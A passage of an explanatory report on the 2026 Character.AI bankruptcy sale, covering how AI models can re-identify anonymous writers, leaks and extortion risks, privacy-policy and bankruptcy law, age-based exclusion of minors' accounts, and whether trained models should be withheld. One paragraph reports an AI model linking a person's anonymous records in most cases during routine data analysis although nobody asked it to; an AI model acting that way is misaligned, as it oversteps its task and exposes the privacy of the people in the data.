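Many of the model's errors followed stereotypes. It mistook 165 of the 360 women for men, often because they had asked about technical subjects. It put none of the 59 people aged 45 or over in the right age group. Age also required the most text, with the model typically needing 70% of a person's history to settle on the right group, compared with 5% for gender or country.

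Models vary widely in how well they recognise a teenager's writing. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) gave six models an answer written by a 17-year-old boy and asked whether the writer was him, a 28-year-old woman or a 45-year-old man. Claude Fable 5 chose correctly in 33 of 36 attempts and DeepSeek V4 in 4 of 42. The weaker models tended to take formal, careful phrasing as a sign of an older writer. The test used one text by one teenager, so the ranking might be quite different for another writer.

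A long chat contains better clues to a user's age than writing style. *Implicit Minor Detection from Multi-Turn Dialogue in High-Risk AI Interactions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes software, built by a Beijing team, that looks for mentions of exams, school timetables and parents' rules. In Chinese test dialogues where nobody stated an age, adding the software to an AI model raised its F1 score for minors by about 6 percentage points. The dialogues were synthetic, so the software's accuracy with real teenagers is unknown. The team wanted to help services protect children, but similar software could also pick out children who had registered as adults.

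### Matching a chat to a named person

A correct guess at someone's age and country still leaves millions of people who fit. In 2026 several groups tested whether AI models could identify an anonymous writer by name.

The models did best with people who had shared a lot about themselves online. Lermen and colleagues took 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum, who had linked to their LinkedIn profiles. They removed the links and other direct identifiers, then gave an AI model a summary of each person's posts and let it search the web. It correctly named 67% of them, and about one in ten of the names it gave was wrong. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4. These users weren't hiding their identities, so the researchers expect most anonymous accounts to be harder to identify.

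People who write more are also easier to trace. In another test, Lermen and colleagues tried to match Reddit users' posts in a general film forum with the same users' posts in smaller ones. When set so that 90% of its matches were correct, the system identified 3% of the users who had mentioned just one film in both places and 48% of those who had mentioned ten or more. A child who has used Character.AI for a year has probably written far more that could be matched than one who tried it for an evening.

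The success rate was much lower for real conversations. In *AgentDoxx*, Wen and Li (2026) searched for the people behind 1,250 interviews about using AI at work, which the publisher had released without names. They found a consistent match for 43, or 3.4%, but had no list of participants to check the matches against.

In *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*, Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026) tested an AI model on 30 ChatGPT conversations with the names masked, and it identified one person. They had selected the 30 from 1,916 conversations for their relevance to privacy. The researchers could confirm the name because the chats came from a group of at most 12 people. They also confirmed 10 identities from 40 of the old AOL search histories, which they had chosen for repeated mentions of the same places, jobs or interests. The results prove that such matches are possible, but they can't be used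 to estimate how often ordinary users could be identified, because both samples were selected.

Someone who has other chats by the same person can compare them with the chat history. Pham, Sheils and colleagues (2026), in *Can Prompt Anonymity Protect Your Identity From LLM Providers?*, tested this on real conversations with OpenAI's models. For up to about 10% of users, they correctly linked at least one anonymous conversation to the same user's earlier ones. With the same settings, they wrongly linked up to 10% of the users who had no earlier conversations on file to someone else's. The typical conversation contained only 45 words from the user, so longer chats might be easier to link.

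None of these experiments used children's chats, and children are probably harder to find through a web search. In Wen and Li's tests on invented interviews based on real people, AI models confidently and correctly named 51% of the professors on average, but 6% of the actors. A professor's publications and employer are easy to look up, while many actors share the same credits. Most 14-year-olds have no professional record, but they may appear in team results, school newsletters and their parents' posts. Ko and colleagues report that competitions and unusual project titles helped to identify some of the AOL users.

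Role-play also makes tracing harder, because a model may treat an invented school or illness as fact. It could then fail to name anyone or name the wrong child. Wen and Li looked at cases where the right name appeared in the search results but the model gave a different answer. In 82% of them, it named a specific wrong person. If that happened with a sexual chat, a child who had never used Character.AI could be blamed for it.

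### What removing names achieves

Removing names prevents someone from finding a child by searching for their name, and it protects the child from a casual reader who doesn't know them. It gives much less protection against someone who is trying to identify the child. Privacy analyst Sydney Saubestre told Smalley that many people don't realise how easily several months of detailed chats can identify them, even when the chats are supposedly anonymous.

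Wen and Li masked the names of people, places and organisations that remained in 143 of their invented interviews, all of which at least one AI model had already traced to the right person. This cut the models' average success rate from 75% to 62%, but at least one model still succeeded with 85% of the interviews. Ordinary phrases, such as a description of a job and how long someone had done it, were often enough to identify the person.

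Replacing identifying details with false ones worked better, reducing the average to 34%. Some models detected the contradictions, though, and treated them as transcription errors. Pham and colleagues could link people's messages about as well after rewriting them in a more uniform style.

Employees who analyze the chats with an AI model could also identify a child without meaning to. Ko and colleagues gave three AI models pairs of small tables and asked ordinary business questions about the data. The same person appeared in both tables, but anonymously in one. Claude 4.5 linked that person's records most often, in 77% of cases, although nobody had asked it to. An instruction to protect privacy reduced this to 7% but slightly lowered the quality of its work.

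Deleting the IP addresses is simpler and more reliable. Anyone who receives the data afterwards then cannot trace the chats to a household, unless they come with other location data.

A company that runs a chat service can remove few names from its working copy of the chats, because users need that copy to resume their stories. Removing names is more useful for extra copies, such as those it might make for research or for training AI models.

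### Extortion and exposure

A company that wants to stay in business is unlikely to blackmail its users, but a thief might, and a thief could steal the archive from Character.AI as easily as from a buyer.

In 2020 a hacker emailed patients of Vastaamo, a Finnish psychotherapy company, and demanded about €200 from each to keep their therapy notes private. The hacker had stolen files on tens of thousands of people, and some of the files appeared online. A Finnish court convicted a man of the crimes in 2024.

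Blackmailers also target teenagers, usually with sexual images. US investigators linked at least 20 suicides to this kind of extortion between October 2021 and March 2023. Blackmail using a child's role-play chats is still conjecture. Text is easier to deny than a photograph, and a child could truthfully say that a story was made up. But a frightened 13-year-old may not think of that, and a child who has written about suicide could be in particular danger if threatened.

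Companion apps have leaked user data too. In 2024 a hacker stole data from Muah.AI, a service for sexual role-play, that linked users' email addresses to descriptions of the partners they wanted. In 2025 researchers found that two other apps, Chattee Chat and GiMe Chat, had left about 43 million messages accessible to anyone who knew where to find them. The data reportedly contained no names, but it did include IP addresses and device identifiers, which someone could compare with other leaks to try to identify users.

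The closest precedent for exposing children is from 2023, when criminals published files from the Minneapolis public schools after the district refused to pay a ransom. Some of the files described sexual assaults on students and suicide attempts. A leak of Character.AI chats could do similar harm, and could spread through a school if even one pupil recognised a classmate.

### Advertising, profiling and contact with the child

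Companies have used sensitive conversations and health details commercially, though the known cases are milder than the worst that could happen. In 2023 the US Federal Trade Commission accused BetterHelp, an online therapy service, of sharing users' email addresses, IP addresses and answers to health questions with Facebook and others for advertising. BetterHelp paid $7.8 million to settle. Pham and colleagues cite announcements by Meta and OpenAI as examples of chatbot companies turning to targeted advertising.

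A buyer could use the archive in the same way, for example by inferring that a girl was unhappy with her body and showing her diet products. There is no evidence that anyone has done this with Character.AI's chats, and the company would take a serious legal risk by doing it with children's chats.

Conversations about suicide have also been reused for other purposes. Crisis Text Line, a US helpline that many teenagers contact, shared conversation data without names with a company that made customer service software until 2022, when it stopped after public criticism. Bankrupt companies can also sell data for AI training. Smalley reports that Google offered Spirit Airlines $10 million for employees' personal data to use in training, in a deal that was still pending in October 2026. Training on chats exposes a child less directly than selling a profile with the child's name, but it creates more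 copies of the chats and means more people could see them.

Individual profiles could do lasting damage if they reached an insurer, a college or an employer years later. This is conjecture, and sharing or using the profiles this way would be illegal in many cases.

Someone could also use the chats to win a child's trust. Lermen and colleagues suggest that criminals could combine anonymous posts with real identities to write more convincing scams, but they did not observe anyone doing so. An adult who wanted to abuse a child could learn from the archive that the child was lonely, which stories she liked and what she had hidden from her parents. Groomers already look for this information by talking to children, and they might get it from the archive before sending a message.

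## What leaving out minors' accounts would cover and miss

On 2 December Character.AI conceded much of what the states had asked for on children. The company wrote in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* that "no accounts of under-18 users, or their associated data," would go to Smirks and Pangs. The November terms had included those accounts, so the change would keep many children's chats from the buyer.

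How many accounts would be left out depends on what "under-18" means, which the company did not define. On a narrow reading, around a million or more accounts with chats written by children could still be sold. The company did not explain what it would do with the accounts it left out. The buyer would also still get the AI models, which Character.AI may have trained on children's chats.

### What the privacy policy allowed

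The states rely on Character.AI's statement in its privacy policy that it does not sell personal information "for monetary consideration". They call the deal a sale because Smirks and Pangs is paying $24.7 million in cash for a package that includes personal information. Character.AI replies that the data is moving with a running business, which its policy allows.

In a filing of 27 October 2026, Character.AI argued that the policy in force when it went bankrupt permitted the transfer of user data. A version of the policy dated 27 August 2025 supports the company. According to *Character.AI's bankruptcy sale and the handling of user chats*, the "Business Transfers" clause in that version states that the company "may disclose certain information" in a merger, an acquisition or a sale of assets.

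The US Trustee was suspicious of that policy because Character.AI had updated it on 1 July 2026, while "actively seeking to sell its assets". Smalley reports that the office wanted the company to explain the earlier versions, including whether they mentioned a transfer in a sale and how users learned of the changes. The policy already had a business-transfer clause in August 2025, so the July update did not introduce it, though it may have widened it.

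Character.AI probably has the better argument on the text alone. Companies that promise not to "sell" data usually mean that they don't trade in it day to day, and a clause on business transfers would be pointless if that promise overrode it. The states have the stronger argument about what users understood. "Certain information" is an odd way to describe the full text of every chat. Few 14-year-olds will have read the clause, and characters had promised some of them secrecy.

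### What the buyer would owe users

After the sale, the contract matters more than the policy. According to the Illinois Attorney General's Office, the November terms left the buyer free to ignore the old policy and refuse users' requests to delete their data or stop using it. The terms also let the buyer transfer the data to an affiliate or another owner without notifying the court, the states or the people who wrote the chats.

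Rijo's (2026) account of the signed contract, *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions*, largely supports this. Character.AI made promises to the buyer about user consent, age checks, minors and its dealings with attorneys general, but all of them expire when the sale closes. The buyer made no privacy or safety commitments for the period after closing. Rijo reports that the contract template the company filed on 5 November contained none of the nine conditions the states had set in October for anyone acquiring the platform and its data.

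The signed contract also depends on a court order that lets the data move "without requiring any further consent of any third parties", clears the buyer of liability for users' earlier interactions with the service, and imposes no duties that the buyer has not accepted.

Sydney Saubestre, the privacy analyst, told Smalley that the old policy would bind a new owner anyway, though the owner could change its practices if users consented. She may be right, but a user or regulator would have to enforce the policy against a buyer holding a court order that limits its liability. The policy would be much easier to enforce if the order required the buyer to follow it.

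In the December announcement, Character.AI wrote that Smirks and Pangs "is committed to maintaining the high safety and privacy standards" of the service. The buyer should therefore have little reason to object if the judge writes those standards into the order.

The judge also has some leverage. According to 凤凰网's *一度与GPT齐名的公司，差点把2100万个账户的隐私偷偷卖了* (2026), an article on a Chinese news portal, the backup bidder, Immersive Holdings, offered $22.5 million in cash. If Smirks and Pangs walked away over a privacy condition that Immersive accepted, creditors would lose $2.2 million in cash, plus any difference in the non-cash parts of the bids. (The company's assurance about under-18 accounts names only Smirks and Pangs, so the order should cover Immersive too.)

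### How bankruptcy law treats a privacy promise

Toysmart, an online toy retailer, closed in 2000 and tried to sell a customer list that included children's names and birthdays, after promising never to share it. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) sued, and a subsidiary of Disney, Toysmart's majority owner, eventually paid $50,000 to have the list destroyed. The case led Congress to add a rule on such sales to the Bankruptcy Code in 2005.

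The rule in section 363(b)(1) applies if the company's privacy policy on the day it files for bankruptcy prohibits passing personally identifiable information to unaffiliated parties. The company can then sell the data only in a way that is consistent with the policy, unless a consumer privacy ombudsman reviews the sale and the judge approves it after a hearing. The judge has to weigh the facts and conditions of the sale, and can approve it only if nobody has shown that it would break other laws.

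If the policy permits the transfer, as Character.AI argues, these restrictions do not apply, although the judge must still approve the sale on ordinary grounds. The appointment of an ombudsman in November doesn't settle whether the restrictions apply, because Character.AI had told the court that no ombudsman was required but that it might agree to one.

The rule also covers only what the Code defines as personally identifiable information. That includes details such as a name, home address, email address or phone number that someone gave to obtain a service, and other information tied to those details that would help identify or contact the person. A chat attached to an account's email address probably qualifies, but one without any account details may not, even if someone could use an AI model to identify the writer.

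The closest recent precedent is *In re 23andMe Holding Co* (2025), in which the U.S. Bankruptcy Court for the Eastern District of Missouri ruled on the sale of a DNA-testing company with about 13 million customers. In that case too, states objected and the judge had to decide which privacy policy applied. The ombudsman had raised the idea of asking customers to opt in, but the judge approved the sale and it closed without an opt-in.

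The Missouri decision on 23andMe helps Character.AI because it shows that a court will let very sensitive data move with a business. But 23andMe's buyer was a non-profit led by the company's co-founder, and it agreed to keep the existing privacy policy and let customers delete their data. Smirks and Pangs made no comparable commitment in its November contract. The Missouri decision also does not bind a judge in Delaware.

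### The children's privacy and state laws

The states have cited several other laws because the judge may have to consider them. The federal one, the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act, requires parental permission for sharing the data of children under 13. It is the clearest obstacle to selling those children's chats, but it doesn't protect a 14-year-old. It also applies to a general service mainly when the company actually knows that a user is under 13, so it may not cover a child who lied about her age.

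For teenagers, the states rely on their own privacy and consumer protection laws, which they say bar the sale of minors' chats. In the filing quoted by Hong, they also say the platform itself cannot be transferred without the safeguards that consumer protection and companion-chatbot laws require.

The first argument may be harder to win than it sounds. California, for example, requires a business to get consent before it sells the data of anyone under 16. But its privacy law does not count a transfer as a sale when a buyer takes over all or part of a business, including in bankruptcy, as long as the buyer keeps using the data as the law allows. A transfer with no limits on later use fits that exception badly, so the states may have a stronger legal case against the missing limits than against the sale itself.

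The states also fear that a buyer could reverse Character.AI's voluntary limits on minors, according to Bot Mutiny's account of North Carolina's release. Leaving current under-18 accounts out of the sale would not stop a new owner from inviting teenagers back.

Lucy Thomson, the ombudsman, is supposed to advise the judge on these questions. North Carolina expects her to file reports that identify privacy problems and propose protections before any assets are sold. Under the Code, she can also suggest alternatives that would reduce harm to consumers. Her findings do not appear to have been made public by 5 December, and Character.AI did not say whether she had asked for the under-18 exclusion.

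### Age now or age then

The company wrote of "accounts of under-18 users", which most naturally means people who are under 18 when the sale closes. The states asked for more, because they object to the sale of chats that users wrote as minors, even if those users are now adults. Character.AI could also go by its own age checks instead of the birth date a user typed in, a choice that matters a great deal for only some children.

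| Whose chats | If stated age at closing decides | If stated age at the time of writing decides | If the company's age checks decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| A 15-year-old who registered honestly | Left out | Left out | Left out |
| A 19-year-old who registered honestly at 16 | Go to the buyer | Chats from before 18 left out | Go to the buyer |
| A 15-year-old who registered as 20, and whom the checks flagged | Go to the buyer | Go to the buyer | Left out |
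| A 15-year-old who registered as 20, and whom the checks missed | Go to the buyer | Go to the buyer | Go to the buyer |

The second row could cover roughly 750,000 accounts. The count of 2.1 million registered minors dates from March 2025, and the sale should close about 21 and a half months later. If the stated ages were spread evenly from 13 to 17, about 36% of those minors will have turned 18 by then. The share is higher if the app attracted more 17-year-olds than 13-year-olds, which seems likely. Users who turned 18 before the count add to the total.

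Character.AI could fairly easily protect chats that adult users wrote as minors. It has a stated birth date for each account and almost certainly a time for each message, so a simple program could find everything a user wrote before turning 18. Young adults who want to keep a story they began at 16 would lose it, unless the company asked for their permission and transferred the old chats of those who said yes.

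The 2.1 million accounts registered to minors are all American, but the service has users worldwide, and the announcement does not limit the exclusion to the United States. Read literally, the exclusion also covers a 15-year-old in Britain or Brazil. Leaving out every registered minor would give the buyer about 19.5 million of the 21.6 million American accounts. The day after the announcement, The News International still put the deal at 21 million accounts, probably repeating the older figure.

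"Associated data" is vague too. It should include a child's chats, IP addresses and any risk score. It is less clear whether it includes a character that a 15-year-old wrote and published, which thousands of adults may since have talked to. Removing the character could disrupt those adults' stories, but keeping it would pass on something a child made, perhaps with personal details in the description.

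### Children who gave an adult age

Excluding accounts by stated age cannot protect children who registered as adults. Nobody outside the company knows how many did, but the number depends on one unknown, the share *f* of all minors' accounts that listed an adult age. The 2.1 million accounts that listed a minor's age are the remaining share, 1 − *f*, so the number of minors' accounts that listed an adult age is 2.1 million × *f*/(1 − *f*).

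| Share of minors' accounts with an adult age (*f*) | Hidden accounts |
|---|---|
| 10% | 230,000 |
| 22% | 590,000 |
| One third | 1.05 million |
| Half | 2.1 million |

Ofcom, the British communications regulator, reported in 2022 that about a third of children aged 8 to 17 with a social media profile had one with an adult age. In 2024 it put the figure at 22%. Two rows in the table are based on these figures. The figures come from another country and other kinds of app, though, and they include children with several profiles even if only one gives an adult age.

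Character.AI's age policies suggest that *f* was lower there at the time of the March 2025 count. The service accepted anyone aged 13 or over, and until late 2024 it gave teenagers much the same experience as adults, so a child gained little by claiming to be 18. Even a nine-year-old only had to claim to be 13. The Pew survey also suggests a lower figure. It implies at most about 2.3 million American users aged 13 to 17, whereas an *f* of one half would mean 4.2 million minors' accounts. Duplicate accounts, younger children and teenagers who had left could explain the difference, but they would have to make up at least about 1.9 million accounts.

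A share of 10% to a third therefore seems reasonable for March 2025, and a half looks too high. The share has probably risen since, because Character.AI closed open-ended chat to under-18s in November 2025, and teenagers who wanted to keep using it then needed an account with an adult age.

The number of minors' accounts the buyer gets depends heavily on the definition. If *f* is one third, minors opened 3.15 million accounts. If the company goes by stated age at closing, it would leave out about 1.35 million and the buyer would get 1.8 million. Under the states' reading, it would withhold the minors' chats in 2.1 million. If *f* is 10%, the buyer would still get nearly a million accounts under the company's likely reading and about 230,000 under the states'. Many of the accounts will be empty or dull, whether sold or left out.

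### What the age checks can add

Character.AI has more evidence of a user's age than a typed birth date. When it announced the 2025 restrictions, it said it would combine its own age-estimation software with outside services such as Persona, which can check a selfie or an identity document. The Kentucky Lantern reported that a company spokesperson later described the removal of open-ended chat for American minors as "going much further than the law requires".

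In a lawsuit, the Kentucky Attorney General alleges that the service "lacks effective age verification" to keep out children under 13. The company does not seem to have published error rates that could be used to check this. The November contract included a promise to the buyer about age checks, but it was among the promises due to expire at closing.

The checks also came late. A 14-year-old who registered as 20 in 2023 and stopped using the service in 2024 never had to pass one, and her chats are still in the archive under an adult's account. The company should already have a list of the accounts its checks flagged in the past year. Leaving those out would be the easiest way to improve the exclusion, and if the company doesn't plan to, the judge could reasonably ask why.

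Running the software over the old chats would catch more children, but it would also wrongly flag many adults. If it recognised 90% of hidden minors and wrongly flagged 5% of adults, it would find about 945,000 of the 1.05 million minors' accounts hidden among the 19.5 million registered to adults, and flag about 920,000 adults by mistake. Both rates are hypothetical, but adults outnumber children so heavily that even a good test would produce many false alarms. The software would also have to go through millions of people's intimate conversations.

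If an adult's account is wrongly flagged as a minor's, its exclusion need not be permanent. The company could hold back every flagged account and release it once the owner confirms they are an adult. Owners who never reply would mostly be people who had left the service, and they would lose little if their old chats stayed out of the sale.

### What happens to the records left behind

Character.AI promised to withhold the excluded accounts from the buyer, but it did not promise to delete them. Unless the court decides otherwise, they stay with the bankrupt company, which will no longer have a chat service to run. It had 18 full-time employees when it filed for bankruptcy, according to 凤凰网, after Disney offered jobs to most of its staff. The company would have little money and little reason to protect the minors' private chats, and it could try to sell them to someone else later.

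Other bankruptcy sales have dealt with this in the contract. The sale terms for the furniture company American Signature excluded customers' Social Security numbers, card numbers, financial information and precise location data, and required the seller to delete them, according to Bondoro's *American Signature*.

Character.AI may not be free to delete everything, because the records are also evidence. Kentucky and Pennsylvania are still suing the company and other states are investigating it, and parties to a lawsuit generally have to preserve relevant material. In many states, people injured as children can still sue for some time after they turn 18. Some families will want the transcripts rather than deletion, because wiping the accounts on 31 December would protect children's privacy but destroy the best proof of what the company's characters said to them.

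A sealed copy would be a sensible compromise. The court could have an independent custodian store the excluded accounts encrypted and offline. The custodian would release them only on a court order or to the user concerned, and destroy the rest after a fixed period. A thief could still steal the archive, but far fewer people would have access to it than to data on a working service. The custodian's fee would presumably come out of the sale proceeds.

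More immediately, young users may lose stories they care about. They can export their data, but the company's help centre gives a wait of three to four weeks, according to 凤凰网. An export requested on 5 December might not be ready until 2 January, two days after the expected closing.

### Why deleting a chat does not change a model

The models are going to Smirks and Pangs as part of the platform. According to Jones, Character.AI discloses that it trains its models on people's interactions and that this data may contain personal information. The company pointed out in its October court filing that users in the UK and the European Union can opt out of training. American teenagers apparently could not opt out. Kentucky alleges that the company used minors' personal and emotional disclosures to improve its model while hiding that it did so.

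During training, a model predicts the next piece of a text, and software slightly adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers inside it, to improve the next prediction. After millions of these steps, the effect of one girl's chat is mixed in with the effects of everyone else's, so the chat isn't stored the way it would be in a database. Deleting it from the company's servers afterwards doesn't reverse any of the adjustments.

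A single child's chats will usually leave only a tiny trace in the model, perhaps a slight change in how it writes dialogue. But models sometimes memorise passages word for word, especially ones that appear repeatedly. In 2021 researchers got GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, to reproduce real people's names, phone numbers and email addresses from its training text. Such a leak would be rare for any one Character.AI user, and filters could block some leaks, but they would still be possible after the company had deleted every chat.

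The only sure way to remove a chat's influence is to train the model again without it. Researchers have developed quicker methods meant to make a model "unlearn" particular data, but it is hard to prove they have worked.

Retraining may be less drastic than it sounds. 凤凰网 reports that after Google hired back Character.AI's founders in 2024, the startup switched from building its own models to adapting open-weight ones, which other developers publish for anyone to use. If the current models are adapted from open-weight ones, the company or the buyer could go back to the published version and repeat only the adaptation, without minors' chats. That would take far less work than training a model from scratch. The sale may also include older models that Character.AI built itself, which would be harder to fix.

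Leaving out minors' accounts would first require knowing which models used which chats. According to Jones, the states' filings show that Character.AI told the proposed buyer it kept records of where each model's transferred training data came from and which consents and policies applied. Those records could show fairly quickly which models used children's chats, and the judge would lose little by having Thomson review them before the models leave the company. However, they would not identify minors who had registered as adults.

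### Whether to hold back the models

The states' November filing asks the judge to exclude certain sensitive data and the models trained on it. Rijo (2026) reports in *What the therapist bot heard* that the Consumer Federation of America also raised model deletion in a letter to the judge, which warned that advertising firms and data brokers could exploit the chats.

Jones describes two FTC cases that the states cite. In 2021 the FTC ordered Everalbum, which ran a photo app, to destroy models and algorithms it had built from users' biometric information. In 2022 WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, and its subsidiary Kurbo had to destroy data from Kurbo's weight-loss programme for children, along with any models or algorithms built with personal information from under-13s. European data protection authorities have also said that deleting a model is a possible remedy when personal data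 has been used unlawfully.

These cases show that American regulators have made companies give up models as well as data. They are weaker precedents for a bankruptcy judge. Both ended in settlements, so no court had to decide whether the remedy was justified when a company objected. In both, the FTC claimed that the company had collected the data unlawfully, and no court has found that Character.AI collected its training data unlawfully. The Kurbo order also covers children under 13, and most of Character.AI's registered minors were older.

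Removing the model also raises practical objections. Registered minors held about a tenth of the American accounts, and a model that learned mostly from adults would be removed because of what it learned from minors. The app cannot run without a model, so adults would lose the service, at least until someone replaced it, and the buyer might pay much less or withdraw. Creditors would bear the loss, although they did not choose the training data. The company might also lose safety training that makes the current models behave better than the ones in the lawsuits.

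The main opposing argument is that a company loses almost nothing by breaking the rules if it can train on children's confessions, delete the originals and sell the result at full price. This argument is strongest for chats from under-13s, where the law on consent is clearest, and weaker for a 17-year-old's adventure story.

Short of destroying the models, the judge could let Smirks and Pangs run the current ones for a few months while it retrains them without registered minors' chats, and forbid it to license or sell the current models in the meantime. This would keep the app running, and both bidders could estimate the cost. Disney's licence complicates this plan because it covers some of Character.AI's technology and may include models trained on the same chats. Character.AI has told the court that Disney is not buying personally identifiable information, but a model trained on children's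 chats might not count as such information.
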